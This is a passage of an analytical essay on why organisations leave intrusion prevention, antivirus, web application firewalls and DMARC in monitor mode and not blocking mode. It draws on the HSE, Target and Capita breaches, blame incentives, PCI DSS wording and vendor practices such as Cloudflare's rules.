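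Showing that monitor mode caused a disaster takes more than evidence of an earlier alert. Investigators also need to know whether the attack would have failed if the software had blocked what it detected, and whether staff could have stopped it just as well by acting promptly on the alert.

### Ireland's Health Service Executive, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services and has about 130,000 staff and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. In May 2021 criminals encrypted most of its systems with Conti ransomware. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, traces the attack to 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file attached to an email. Within five days the attacker had set up a way to keep control of the employee's computer after a restart.

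On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software on the computer detected two tools that ransomware groups often use. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testing defences, lets an intruder control a machine remotely, and Mimikatz extracts passwords from Windows. The antivirus software was in monitor mode, so it let both run.

Investigators found no significant activity by the attacker in the next five weeks. On 7 May the attacker installed more malware on the first computer, started using accounts with high privileges and broke into the HSE's servers. The antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers that day, but the HSE had set it only to monitor there too. By 12 May the attacker had also entered seven hospitals.

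The HSE's security supplier emailed on 12 May about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan, which the HSE ran the same day. On 13 May the supplier wrote again to say that the software had detected threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May and had not dealt with them. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The attacker ran the ransomware at about 1 a.m. on 14 May.

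The HSE's managers estimated that the attacker encrypted 80% of its IT environment. To contain the attack, the HSE switched off all its systems, and staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and email. Many went back to pen and paper. The attacker released a working decryption key on 20 May, but by 21 September the HSE had still not restored 12 of its 1,087 applications. The US health department's briefing *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022) adds that the attacker copied 700 gigabytes of unencrypted data, including health information.

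The financial cost is less clear. HHS mentions a "large financial cost" but gives no figure. According to PwC, the HSE expected its yearly IT operating budget to rise from €82 million to €140 million in 2022. That increase is a poor measure of the damage, because the HSE still had at least 30,000 computers running Windows 7 and would have had to spend heavily anyway.

Blocking on 31 March would have stopped both tools on the first infected computer. It might not have removed the attacker, who already had access to that computer and could have come back with a version the software did not recognise. This would probably have been easy, since nobody had updated the computer's virus definitions for over a year. PwC also dates the earliest unauthorised access to the HSE's systems to 14 December 2020, so there may have been another way in.

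A person who read the alert could have done more than the software, by disconnecting the computer, looking for other infected machines and changing the passwords in the 44 days before the ransomware ran. But the HSE did not watch its antivirus alerts around the clock. It had about 15 full-time posts in cybersecurity, including two students, and most of these staff came from general IT. With so few people to read alerts, monitor mode gave the HSE very little protection.

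### The organisations that prevented encryption

The attacker encrypted systems at six of the seven hospitals, all except the one PwC calls Hospital A. The attacker also entered Ireland's Department of Health but encrypted little there. Because these organisations faced the same attacker in the same week, they are the closest thing to a control group in any of the three cases.

| Organisation | What its security software did | What its staff did | Did the ransomware run? |
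|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Detected Cobalt Strike and let it run | Ran scans and asked for servers to be restarted | Yes |
| Hospital C | Detected Cobalt Strike but failed to quarantine it | Asked a supplier, who called the risk low | Yes |
| Hospital A | Deleted malware on several systems | Hired outside responders and reset 4,500 passwords | No |
| Department of Health | Blocked the ransomware on most systems | Called in outside responders | On a small part |

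Hospital A's antivirus software found and deleted malware on 11 May. The next day the hospital hired specialists, reset the passwords, changed its firewall settings and warned the HSE that the activity seemed to be coming from the HSE itself. The HSE investigated the warning on 13 May and wrongly concluded that Hospital A was the source of the threat.

The Department of Health heard from its own security supplier on 13 May and contacted the National Cyber Security Centre. Outside responders installed new detection and response software on most of the department's systems. When the attacker tried to run the ransomware, this software blocked it on the vast majority of them.

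Both organisations therefore blocked and had people investigating, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of blocking and investigation. It does suggest that blocking without investigation is not enough. On 10 May, Hospital C asked its supplier whether it should worry about the Cobalt Strike alerts. The supplier answered that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, and the hospital did not investigate, but the software had failed to quarantine the files. An operator in blocking mode can make the same mistake if its staff assume that a blocked attack is over.

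The organisations also differed in ways unrelated to mode. Hospital A had people who noticed the alerts and had security tools they could use straight away, so it might have done better than its neighbours with any setting. Blocking the ransomware saved its systems, but the attacker had already opened files there on 12 May, and investigators later found that some of the hospital's information had been exposed.

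### Target, 2013

In late 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal information of up to 70 million customers from Target. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses while Target was still investigating.

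The thieves got into Target's network on 12 November, reportedly with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the company's tills with software that copied card details from memory. That day they installed a second program on a Target server to send the stolen data out. Target's FireEye malware-detection system sent an urgent alert about this program, and again when the thieves installed updated versions on 2 and 3 December. Data began leaving on 2 December. Target's executives testified that they learned of the theft ten days later, from the Justice Department.

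FireEye's product could delete malware automatically. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes Finkle and Heavey of Reuters, who report that Target's security team had turned this function off before the attack. They cite a Bloomberg Businessweek article, which relied on two people who had audited FireEye's role after the breach. The Senate Commerce Committee gives the same account but cites the same article, so it does not independently confirm that the function was off.

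Neither account gives Target's reason. Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned automatic deletion off, because the feature was known for mistaking legitimate data for malware and could hold up a company's email and web traffic. The same fear has kept many IPS operators from blocking. Target's team may well have shared it, but the experts were speaking of customers in general.

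Deleting the program on 30 November would have removed it two days before any data left. The Senate Commerce Committee accordingly writes that Target could potentially have blocked the program's effect by allowing automatic deletion or following up the alerts. But the alerts were about the program that moved the data out, so the infected tills would have gone on collecting card details. The thieves, who replaced the program twice within days anyway, could also have tried a version that FireEye's system missed. Deletion would probably have delayed the theft, and the delay would have helped most if Target's staff had used it to find the infected tills.

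Target's staff had some excuse for not reacting, because the alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary". The committee's staff suggest that people might have dismissed it if the system raised frequent alarms. But Target's Symantec antivirus software had also flagged the same server around 28 November. A false alarm is much less likely when independent detectors agree, so Target could have left automatic deletion off for most alerts and still isolated a server that both products had flagged.

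### Capita, 2023

Capita runs services such as pensions administration for other organisations. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined it £14 million over a breach that exposed the data of 6,656,037 people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the times of the main events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
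| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita quarantines the computer |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker begins copying data out |
| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker begins deploying ransomware |

Capita therefore took 58 hours after the first alert to isolate the computer. By then the attacker had spent more than two days with a domain administrator account, which gives wide control over a company's Windows network.

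According to the ICO's statement on the fine, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), Capita's software took some immediate automated action but left isolating the computer to the security team. In this respect, Capita was in much the same position as an operator whose IPS only raises alerts.

If the software had isolated the computer at 08:00, it would have acted more than four hours before the attacker logged in as an administrator. The attacker would then have needed another infected computer or usable passwords stolen within eight minutes. Automatic isolation would very likely have stopped this attack, or at least forced the attacker to start again.

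Staff could have done the same by responding promptly. Capita's policy was to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, according to *Lessons from the ICO's Capita enforcement action*, a summary by the law firm Trethowans. Even a response at 09:00 would have left over three hours to spare. The summary adds that the ICO found Capita's security operations centre understaffed and well below its response targets for at least six months before the attack.

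Capita isolated the computer, ran antivirus software on it and changed the user's password, but the attacker kept exploring the network and began copying data five days later. Isolating the computer on the first morning would probably have been enough, but it made little difference on the third day because the attacker no longer depended on that computer.

Better barriers inside the network would also have helped. The ICO faulted Capita for failing to stop the attacker from gaining higher privileges and moving between systems, as well as for responding slowly. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements following March 2023* (2025) also concludes that companies should fix the gaps they find through penetration tests, in which they pay specialists to attack their systems.

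### Would the attackers have found another way?

Blocking one tool or program does not make an attacker give up. In the Irish case, for example, the attacker made many failed attempts to log in at Hospital A, then probably got in through a known flaw that the hospital had not patched.

Attackers can also turn the blocking software off. The DFIR Report's *Conti Ransomware* (2021) describes another attack with the same ransomware, in which the intruders changed a central Windows setting to disable Microsoft's antivirus software across the network. NCC Group's *Conti-nuation* reports that in later attacks, Conti operators tried to remove the victim's antivirus product once they had access, and used that product's own service accounts to move between machines.

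These methods generally require high privileges, which attackers rarely have at the start. The objection therefore applies strongly to blocking on the HSE's servers on 7 May, when the attacker was already using privileged accounts, but less to blocking on the first computer on 31 March. At Capita, it applies more strongly from 12:21 on the first day.

A determined attacker might still have got through later, but each new attempt takes time and may set off another alert. PwC describes the HSE's attacker as noisy, using well-known tools and making little effort to hide. A criminal looking for any hospital to extort may also move on to an easier one. That would have spared the HSE, although the total harm to hospitals might not have fallen by as much.

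### The cases nobody reports

Investigators write reports about breaches, so published accounts omit most cases where monitor mode worked. If a bank analyst sees an alert and unplugs the computer in time, the bank has no reason to publish anything. An attack that a system blocks is even less likely to lead to a report.

Suppose 1,000 companies leave blocking off, another 1,000 turn it on, and 20 in each group suffer a serious breach. Some reports on the first group will describe an attack that the software detected but let through. A reader could easily conclude that monitor mode is dangerous, although it made no difference to the number of breaches. Reports on the second group will describe attacks that the software missed or that bypassed it, and few people will think of these as failures of blocking mode.

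Testing whether monitor mode makes breaches more likely requires the number of organisations in each mode as well as the number of breaches. If about half of all companies were in monitor mode, as the Ponemon Institute's 2013 figure for web application firewalls suggests, about half of breached companies would have been in monitor mode even if the mode had no effect. The comparison also has to allow for the likelihood that organisations that block have more staff and better software.

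The Irish comparison suffers less from this problem because it includes two organisations that prevented encryption. Even so, the details of their success became public only because the HSE failed to stop the attack in March and a 157-page review was commissioned afterwards.

Investigators also know which alert mattered, whereas the staff at the time did not. *Target ignored its own warning system* mentions that hackers set off almost 60,000 alarms at the retailer Neiman Marcus, and that staff ignored them as false positives. Saying afterwards that someone should have investigated one of them is much easier than saying which other work they should have dropped. This weakens the claim that staff would have stopped these attacks by responding promptly, more so for Target, whose alert was generic, than for Capita, whose software had rated the alert as high priority.

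The HSE's software let two recognised attack tools run because it was in monitor mode. Selection bias affects estimates of how common such failures are, but not the facts of this case.

### Was the problem staffing rather than mode?

Staff had 44 days to act before the ransomware at the HSE, two days before data left Target, and over four hours before the attacker became an administrator at Capita. People who blame understaffing can fairly argue that the software raised an alert, as it should have, and that an organisation that ignores its alerts probably neglects much else. The HSE had serious gaps in 25 of the 28 controls that PwC considers most effective against ransomware, so its defences would still have been very weak if it had changed one antivirus setting.

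But short staffing lowers r, the chance that someone acts on an alert in time, which strengthens the case for blocking. An operator who cannot quickly hire more analysts may be able to turn on blocking in an afternoon.

A rough calculation suggests that isolating a computer after an alert would have been a sensible default for Capita. Suppose that isolating an employee's computer by mistake costs £500 in lost work, and that one in 1,000 real alerts would lead to a breach if nobody responded. If a breach costs £14 million, the size of the fine alone, the average loss from a real alert is £14,000. Isolation then saves money on average if more than about 3% of such alerts are real. If staff stop 80% of attacks in time, the threshold rises to 15%, but the share of high-priority alerts that are real may well be higher than that. The £500 and the one in 1,000 are assumptions, but isolation would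 remain a sensible default even if the true costs differed a good deal.

A hospital has more to lose from a wrongful block, because antivirus software that deletes a file needed by an imaging system could interrupt care at many sites at once. That risk is a good reason not to let the software block everything it suspects, but a weak reason to let Mimikatz run on an ordinary office computer, where hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it. The HSE could have blocked a short list of such tools and left the software in monitor mode for everything else while tuning it.

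Staff will not always have as much time to respond as they had at the HSE. In the attack The DFIR Report describes, the intruders encrypted every system within two and a half hours of Cobalt Strike appearing on the network. A team that met Capita's one-hour target could have stopped them, but not if the alert had come at night with nobody on duty. Attacks run by AI agents may leave even less time.

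The intruders in these three cases needed several steps to reach what they wanted, so each alert came early enough to be useful. An SQL injection can succeed with a single request, so an alert from a web application firewall may leave staff no time to respond. Blocking is therefore worth more there than these cases suggest, provided that the rule also catches the reworded request the attacker will probably send next.

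## Who decides whether to block, and who is blamed?

When a firewall starts refusing customers' orders, complaints usually arrive the same day, and the change records show who turned blocking on. But a company may not learn until much later, if ever, that a firewall in monitor mode let an attack through. Target learned of its data theft from the Justice Department. Even after a company discovers an attack, managers may blame the criminals, the programmer who wrote the vulnerable page or the analyst who missed the alert, rather than whoever chose monitor mode. Sometimes nobody chose it, because it was the product's default.

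An engineer who controls the setting therefore has a personal reason to leave blocking off, whether or not blocking would be better for the organisation.

### What suits the engineer and what suits the shop

Suppose blocking on a rule would cause an online shop one outage a year, costing £20,000 in lost orders, while leaving the rule on alert would let through one attack every ten years, costing £500,000. Alerting would cost the shop £50,000 a year on average, compared with £20,000 for blocking, so the shop should block.

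Now suppose that managers would blame the engineer for 90% of outages but only 20% of attacks. She would then be blamed an average of 0.9 times a year if she set the rule to block, and 0.02 times if she left it on alert. Even if blame for an attack damaged her career 20 times as much as blame for an outage, she would still do better to leave the rule on alert, because the expected damage would be 0.4 rather than 0.9 times that of being blamed for one outage.

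She chooses differently from the shop because she bears a larger share of the cost of blocking than of the cost of alerting, which in effect raises her break-even probability above the shop's. If she bore a tenth of each cost, she would lose £2,000 a year by blocking and £5,000 by alerting, so she would block.

Dividing the consequences unequally can also lead to too much blocking. A shop's security manager who would lose his job over a breach but never hears about lost orders has a reason to turn on blocking for rules that cost the shop more than they save.

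An engineer who leaves blocking off should worry that, after a serious breach, investigators may trace the damage to that setting, as they did at Ireland's HSE. But the UK regulator fined Capita itself, not whoever had left its staff to isolate infected computers.

### Who holds the decision

If blame affects the decision to block, it matters who decides. An operations team answers mainly for keeping services running, so it has more to lose from blocking legitimate traffic than a security team does.

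In their 2021 survey for Fastly, Grady and DeMattia found that 32% of respondents said IT operations was primarily responsible for securing web applications. 21% named developers or DevOps teams (which both write and run software), 18% named security and 11% named cloud engineering. 25% said their organisation had centralised the responsibility. 55% said different teams shared it but planned to merge their roles, and 18% said different teams shared it and had no such plans.

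These figures are consistent with the argument from blame, but they don't show who could change a firewall's mode. A security team might own the firewall and still need the application owner's agreement before blocking. Fastly also stood to gain from reporting that responsibility was scattered, since the paper recommends a single product that covers everything. Still, 29% of respondents named difficulty coordinating tasks between application owners and security as one of their three biggest problems with their tools.

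In a 2013 Ponemon Institute survey, 58% of respondents said that they, or their organisation's security practitioner, reported to the chief information officer (CIO), and 17% said the chief information security officer. A CIO is usually responsible for both running and protecting the systems, and so may be better placed than anyone below them to weigh an outage against a breach. But a CIO who hears about every outage and few of the successful attacks could still favour monitor mode.

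One question in that survey touched on who decides. Asked why their next-generation firewalls lacked finely adjusted controls on applications, 43% of respondents said management set the level. But only 9% listed a lack of organisational alignment among their five greatest network security risks, the lowest share for any of the 15 options. Either most organisations had no serious conflict over such decisions, or their staff didn't see it as a security risk.

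### What security staff told researchers

Two interview studies give more detail than the surveys but cover far fewer people. *The Challenges of Using an Intrusion Detection System* (Werlinger, Hawkey and colleagues, 2008) analyses nine interviews with practitioners who had discussed intrusion detection. Werlinger also spent 15 hours working with two senior security specialists who were installing an IDS at a large academic institution.

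The specialists ruled out automatic blocking because it would have "gone against the open culture" of the institution. They were security staff, not an operations team protecting its own services. Their version of the product could not block anyway, so they had little reason to examine closely whether it should.

The specialists also struggled to decide where to put the sensor. Other administrators ran the most important networks, and security was usually not their main priority. The specialists had not involved these administrators from the start, and doing so now would have meant extra work. So they chose a less important network, although they expected less interesting reports from it.

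This suggests that engineers may hold off on blocking because they need the agreement of the people whose traffic would be blocked, and getting it takes time. This could happen even if they didn't fear blame and had made no judgement about costs. The two specialists gave up even watching the critical networks to avoid involving the administrators, so they probably wouldn't have asked those administrators to accept blocking.

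One interviewee's organisation had an IPS that "just kind of sits there". Blocking can also make an operator's work easier. Another practitioner wanted intrusion prevention so that staff could install patches quarterly instead of rushing to install each one when Microsoft released it. Six of the nine interviewees and both specialists worked at academic institutions, which probably care more about an open culture than a bank would.

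For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, where staff watch for and investigate alarms. Five of the centres belonged to companies that monitored other organisations' networks.

A lead analyst at one of these companies said its job was to notify customers: "We don't have the authority to shut down communications". The customer decided what to do. Ireland's HSE had a similar arrangement with its security supplier in 2021.

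An analyst at another centre said security teams were there "to maintain availability above all else", because customers' loss of service was what led to fines. This is the clearest evidence in either study of an unequal penalty. But it is one person's account, and a fine for an outage is also a real cost to the employer.

At a third company, where analysts could only send alerts, an engineer said that most were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported many to be safe. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute this to pressure to avoid looking incompetent or incurring fines. When analysts gain by passing on doubtful alarms, customers have more alarms to read and may take longer to reach a real one.

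In the survey, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems could not handle detection and preliminary analysis alone. They have an interest in saying so, because this is their own work, but 14 of them also said their monitoring tools frequently raised false positives.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the interviews in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) had instead found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. Both findings could be right. An analyst who can dismiss a familiar false alarm in seconds may not mind seeing it every day, but if the system blocked the traffic, each false alarm might lose the organisation a sale. Kokulu and colleagues also found inherent disagreements between the centres' managers and their analysts, so researchers who interview only one of these groups may misunderstand why an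 organisation does not block.

The two interview studies show that some people who receive alerts lack authority to block, and that some feel more pressure over availability than over attacks, but they do not show how common either is. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers they could reach, and most of their interviewees were in the UK. Neither study was designed to measure how fear of blame affects the choice of mode.

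### What an auditor accepts

An outside rule could require operators to block. The obvious candidate is the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which applies to businesses that handle card payments. For public-facing web applications, Requirement 6.4.2 calls for an automated system, such as a WAF, that "continually detects and prevents web-based attacks".

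Blocking is optional, however, because the last condition in the list allows the operator to have the system "either block web-based attacks or generate an alert that is immediately investigated". A firewall in monitor mode can therefore pass an audit if somebody investigates its alerts immediately.

The requirement became mandatory after 31 March 2025. Until then, instead of installing such a system, a business could have its applications reviewed at least once a year and after significant changes. Version 4.0.1 of the standard still seems to have been current in July 2026, when Malone (2026) announced a new guide to it in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. The council had asked for comments on the same version in June.

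Companies that sell firewalls describe the requirement differently. Fortra, which offers a managed WAF, says the standard requires a system that actively prevents attacks and doesn't merely detect them. This fits the opening words of 6.4.2 but not the alternative at the end. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* lists rules in blocking mode as evidence of compliance, which is stricter than the standard's wording. open-appsec, another firewall vendor, explains how customers can meet the same requirement and mentions its Detect mode, which only writes logs and would not be enough if nobody read them.

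The standard's customized approach also lets a business meet a stated objective by its own method. The objective here is to protect public web applications "in real time against malicious attacks". A business that only alerts would find it harder to argue that it meets this objective, since an SQL injection can finish before an investigator opens the alert.

Under a strict reading of 6.4.2, businesses with too few staff face the most pressure to block. A company with nobody on duty at night cannot immediately investigate an alert that arrives then, so it should block at least during those hours. The break-even formula would usually lead to the same conclusion.

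In practice, whether unread alerts are discovered depends largely on the assessor. Under the standard, assessors examine the firewall's settings and logs and interview the people responsible. If nobody is reading the alerts, an assessor who compares the times of alerts with the times of investigations would soon find out, but one who only sees that the firewall is running and hears that staff follow up alerts might not. The requirement sets no limit in minutes for investigating an alert.

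Passing the audit can also give an engineer more reason to leave blocking off. If a breach follows, she can point out that the firewall met the standard. If she had turned blocking on and caused an outage, the audit report would be a poor defence, because her managers would know that the standard allowed her to leave it off.

### The people who run the service may be right

An engineer's reluctance to block may reflect sound judgement rather than a failure of incentives, because the people who run a service often know better than security staff what damage a wrongful block would do.

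One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a customer that sold what he took to be a folding side table, apparently called a "drop table". In SQL, "drop table" is a command to delete part of a database, so every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection. Someone who knew the catalogue would recognise an order, but a security analyst who didn't might see repeated attacks on the database. Blocking on that rule would have stopped the shop from selling the table.

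In another case, analysts noticed heavy outgoing connections from a customer's network to another company. They investigated and found that the customer had recently bought that company. An automatic block could have cut the new subsidiary off from its owner.

In most of the false positives these analysts complained about, the rule matched what it was meant to match, but the activity had a legitimate business purpose. A vendor cannot easily remove such alarms by writing better rules, because it lacks the necessary information about the customer. The person who has that information is often the one who refuses to block.

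Fear of blame may even lead to the right decision. If a company loses far more from outages than from attacks, its managers have good reason to be harder on engineers who cause outages. An engineer who responds to that pressure is acting on the company's real costs, even if she never calculates them. Security staff and vendors aren't neutral judges of the operator's caution either, because security staff may lose their jobs over a breach and vendors want customers to use what they bought.

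Operators may also be right without being able to say why. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a field study in which 12 employees of one security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever give a correct justification. An engineer who refuses to block because "it would break things" may therefore know more than the answer suggests. But 17% of the judgements were wrong, so a manager could not safely accept every unexplained refusal.

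The book chapter *Why Most People Shouldn’t Run Intrusion Prevention Systems* argues that these systems typically aren't cost-effective and that small companies in particular should think carefully before buying one. A small company that has already bought an IPS might reasonably decide that tuning it is not worth an employee's time.

Operators' knowledge of the service explains selective blocking better than it explains never blocking at all. An engineer who knows about the folding table can exempt the product's order form and block SQL injection everywhere else. The selective blocking that SANS found in 2013 is consistent with operators using their judgement. If a firewall has blocked nothing on any rule for years, neglect, fear of blame or a shortage of staff seems a more likely explanation.

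### Telling blame from judgement

Asking operators for their reasons is unlikely to settle whether fear of blame makes them reluctant to block. The Ponemon Institute's 2013 list of reasons did not include fear of blame, and an engineer who feared it could honestly have chosen false positives, since those would get her into trouble.

Researchers could instead study the rules that operators have refused to block on. Application owners would first estimate how much harm a wrongful block would do on each page, and independent reviewers would then decide which of the logged matches were real attacks. If operators are judging well, the share of matches that were real attacks should be below the break-even probability for most of the refused rules. If operators are refusing because they fear blame, the share should be well above it for many rules, especially where managers could easily trace an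 outage to one person.

Comparing organisations by who is in charge would be easier but less conclusive. ESG asked organisations both who was responsible for web application security and whether they had moved tools to monitor mode, so its data might show whether such moves were more common where operations teams were responsible than where security teams were. A difference would fit both explanations, because operations staff have more to fear from outages and also know more about their cost. Studying the mergers that 55% of organisations were planning would raise the same problem, unless researchers also compared total losses from outages and attacks before and after each merger.

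A cleaner test would change the blame without changing what anyone knows. A large company could choose half of its application teams at random and promise them in writing that nobody would be punished for a wrongful block if they had followed an agreed procedure. If those teams then blocked on more rules than the others, fear of blame had probably been stopping them. The company would still need to compare the two groups' losses, because some of that fear might have been preventing expensive mistakes.

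## What has led operators to turn blocking on?

Engineers who leave blocking off need a better rule if the current one is unreliable, or someone to share the decision if they fear blame. Vendors and governments have tried to supply both, but few have counted how many operators turned blocking on as a result. The best counts come from email, where anyone can look up how a domain's owner has configured the equivalent setting.

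### Rules that vendors test first

The security company Trend Micro ships intrusion prevention rules for important server applications in a "Detect Only" mode. The company monitors these rules for some time and, if it confirms they cause no false detections, changes them to "Prevent" in the next update. Rules against important, high-risk flaws always ship in "Prevent" instead.

This lets a vendor find mistakes that a single operator would miss. Suppose a rule wrongly matches one request in a million. A website with 10,000 requests a day would get one false alarm every 100 days on average, so a two-week trial would probably produce none. A thousand such websites together would produce about ten a day.

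The vendor is less likely to find a mistake that affects only one customer, such as the shop that sold a "drop table". Trend Micro also doesn't say how long it watches a rule, how many it withdraws, or how many customers leave the converted rules on.

There is a little evidence that operators block more when they trust the rules. In 2008, TippingPoint's customers blocked on a larger share of their rules than its rivals' customers did, according to a study that TippingPoint paid for. Morton (2008), in *Re: IDP/IDS products*, told a mailing list that the University of Washington ran six TippingPoint devices inline and had few, if any, reports of false positives. He also mentioned past device failures and slow traffic, but the university had kept the devices inline. Some false positives may have gone unreported, since a student whose connection drops may just try again.

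### A schedule for leaving monitor mode

Contrast Security's *Block mode vs. Monitor mode* gives a fuller plan for moving to blocking than most vendors' instructions do. Unlike a WAF, the company's software runs inside an application and detects attacks by what the code does with a request, but its operators face the same choice between monitoring and blocking.

Customers start with their critical applications and leave every rule in monitor mode for two to four weeks. They then spend one or two weeks reviewing all the alerts for false positives. Three to six weeks after starting, they begin blocking on high-confidence rules, still only in the critical applications. They extend blocking to other applications as they validate more rules.

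An operator who worried mainly about outages would probably begin with an unimportant website. Starting with the critical applications focuses the staff's time where a breach would do the most damage, and a trouble-free trial on a minor website would be little evidence that blocking is safe on the payment page.

Contrast Security also tells customers that leaving a rule in monitor mode on a critical application should be "a deliberate, documented decision, not a default". This is a sensible answer to the problem of blame, because investigators can then trace a missed attack to whoever chose monitor mode as easily as they can trace an outage to whoever turned blocking on.

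The plan has no deadline for its last two phases, so a customer could block on three rules and stop there. Contrast Security claims a far lower false positive rate than perimeter tools such as WAFs, but it doesn't give the rate or say how many customers complete the plan.

### Detecting first and deciding later

Blocking can make tuning harder by leaving the log incomplete. According to Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026), the company's existing rules have this problem because a block ends the inspection before the remaining rules run.

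Suppose an operator blocks on one rule and is testing another. If 95 attacks match both rules and five legitimate requests match only the new one, the new rule's log may contain only those five requests. The log is a fair measure of what the new rule would add, but the operator could wrongly conclude that the rule never recognises an attack.

In March 2026 Cloudflare announced a design that separates detection from blocking. The firewall runs all of its signatures on every request and records the matches. The customer writes a separate rule that determines what happens to the request. Blocking no longer cuts the inspection short, so the customer can block and still see every match.

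Each signature has a confidence level, high or medium, and one or more categories, such as SQL injection. A customer can block requests that match a high-confidence signature and challenge those that match only a medium-confidence one. This resembles the two thresholds that come out best in the break-even calculation. The customer can also check a planned rule against past traffic before turning it on.

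Cloudflare suggests that blocking is safer with signatures that rarely matched past traffic. Choosing signatures this way limits the number of wrongful blocks, but it doesn't show what share of the matches are attacks. If a signature matches ten requests a month, all ten could be legitimate orders.

The idea is less new than the announcement suggests. The OWASP rules normally score the whole request before the firewall blocks it, so people using them could already keep most of this information.

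The design also makes it easier to stay in monitor mode. Until a customer writes a blocking rule, Cloudflare can inspect a request after sending it on to the website, so detection adds no delay. Once the customer blocks, Cloudflare has to finish the inspection before sending the request on, which may slow it down. Cloudflare's existing managed rules block by default, but the new signatures only record attacks until the customer writes a blocking rule.

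Cloudflare was also developing a way to compare each request with the website's response. If an SQL injection attempt gets an error page, it probably failed, but if it gets a list of usernames, it very likely worked. Operators could use this to estimate how many attacks would do harm, which they need for L in the break-even formula. This would not work for blocked requests, because those never get a response.

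The new signatures were in early access when Cloudflare announced them, and it gave no figures on how many customers then chose to block.

### When an exploit is already in use

On 9 December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, became public. An attacker who could get certain text into a program's log could make the server run the attacker's code. In *CVE-2021-44228*, Gabor and Bluehs announced three Cloudflare rules that looked for such text in a request's headers, body and address. They later added that all three now blocked by default, so at least one presumably hadn't at first.

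Researchers reported a second Log4j flaw within a week. The same three rules stopped attacks on it, according to *Protection against CVE-2021-45046, the additional Log4j RCE vulnerability* (Gabor and Bluehs, 2021). A fourth rule gave broader protection but caused more false positives.

In 2025, Cloudflare's security partners gave it advance warning of the React2Shell flaw. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it released its rules at 5 p.m. GMT on 2 December, the day before the flaw became public, and set them to block for both free and paying customers. The rule's description at first mentioned only the general type of attack, so attackers could not learn from it where to look. The next day, Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) added React and the flaw's reference number to the description and left the detection unchanged.

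Attackers began scanning for vulnerable websites within hours of the disclosure. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* counts 582 million matches between 3 December and the afternoon of 11 December. The rules prevented fewer break-ins than that, because much of the traffic came from automated scanners, some carrying the names of security teams, and many of the websites they tried were probably not vulnerable.

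The break-even formula shows why blocking makes sense in such a week. Suppose one real attack in 100 reaches an unpatched server, where it costs 50,000. The average loss per real attack, L, is then 500. The attack takes a single request, so r is close to zero. If a wrongful block costs 20, blocking is worthwhile when more than about 4% of matches are real. A rule written for one exploit should easily exceed that threshold.

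Once the operator patches the software, L for that attack falls almost to zero. The rule could then go back to monitor mode at little risk, though there is not much reason to change it if it has caused no trouble.

Emergency rules suit only some flaws. When developers disclosed another group of flaws in React and Next.js in 2026, Cloudflare told customers in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that existing rules already blocked some of the attacks. It was still investigating three high-severity flaws, and promised new rules for them only if the rules would not break applications. Operators may therefore accept emergency rules partly because the provider has held back those that could break applications.

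Attackers also look for ways around new rules, and Cloudflare soon had to add another rule to catch attempts to bypass its React2Shell rule. An attacker can place the exploit beyond the part of the request that the firewall inspects. Miggo, a security company, reports that Cloudflare raised its inspection limit to 1 megabyte for all customers, the change it was making when its 5 December outage began. According to Miggo, Cloudflare then restored the old limits because of false positives, which left some paying customers with a limit of 8 kilobytes. Cloudflare told customers to install the patch as soon as possible, even if the firewall was protecting them.

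### Ordering agencies to enforce

An organisation that orders others to block must be able to check that they have done so, which is easy with email. Anyone can put a false address in a message's "From" line, but a standard called DMARC helps receiving servers recognise the forgery. The servers check whether the message came from a server the domain's owner has listed, or carries the owner's digital signature.

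The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail both checks. `p=none` is equivalent to monitor mode because the owner requests no action but can collect reports. Under `p=quarantine`, failing messages go to the junk folder, and under `p=reject`, the receiving server refuses them.

Like firewall operators, owners hesitate to enforce because they might block legitimate traffic. If a company forgets to list the firm that sends its payslips, `p=reject` could stop its employees from getting them. Robert Holmes of Proofpoint, an email security company, told eWEEK that "the stakes are high if you get it wrong and good email gets blocked".

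In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to adopt DMARC. The order, *BOD 18-01*, gave them 90 days to publish at least `p=none` and one year to reach `p=reject`. They had to report progress every 30 days.

Few federal domains were enforcing DMARC beforehand. According to Agari's *Twenty-Five Percent of Email "From" U.S. Federal Agencies is Fraudulent or High-Risk*, 9% of more than 1,300 federal domains quarantined or rejected failing messages, 9% only monitored and 82% had no DMARC record. Audits published by the Internet Society show that the enforcing share of top federal sites rose slowly, from 9% in May 2016 to 14% in October 2017. At that pace it would have reached about 18% a year later.

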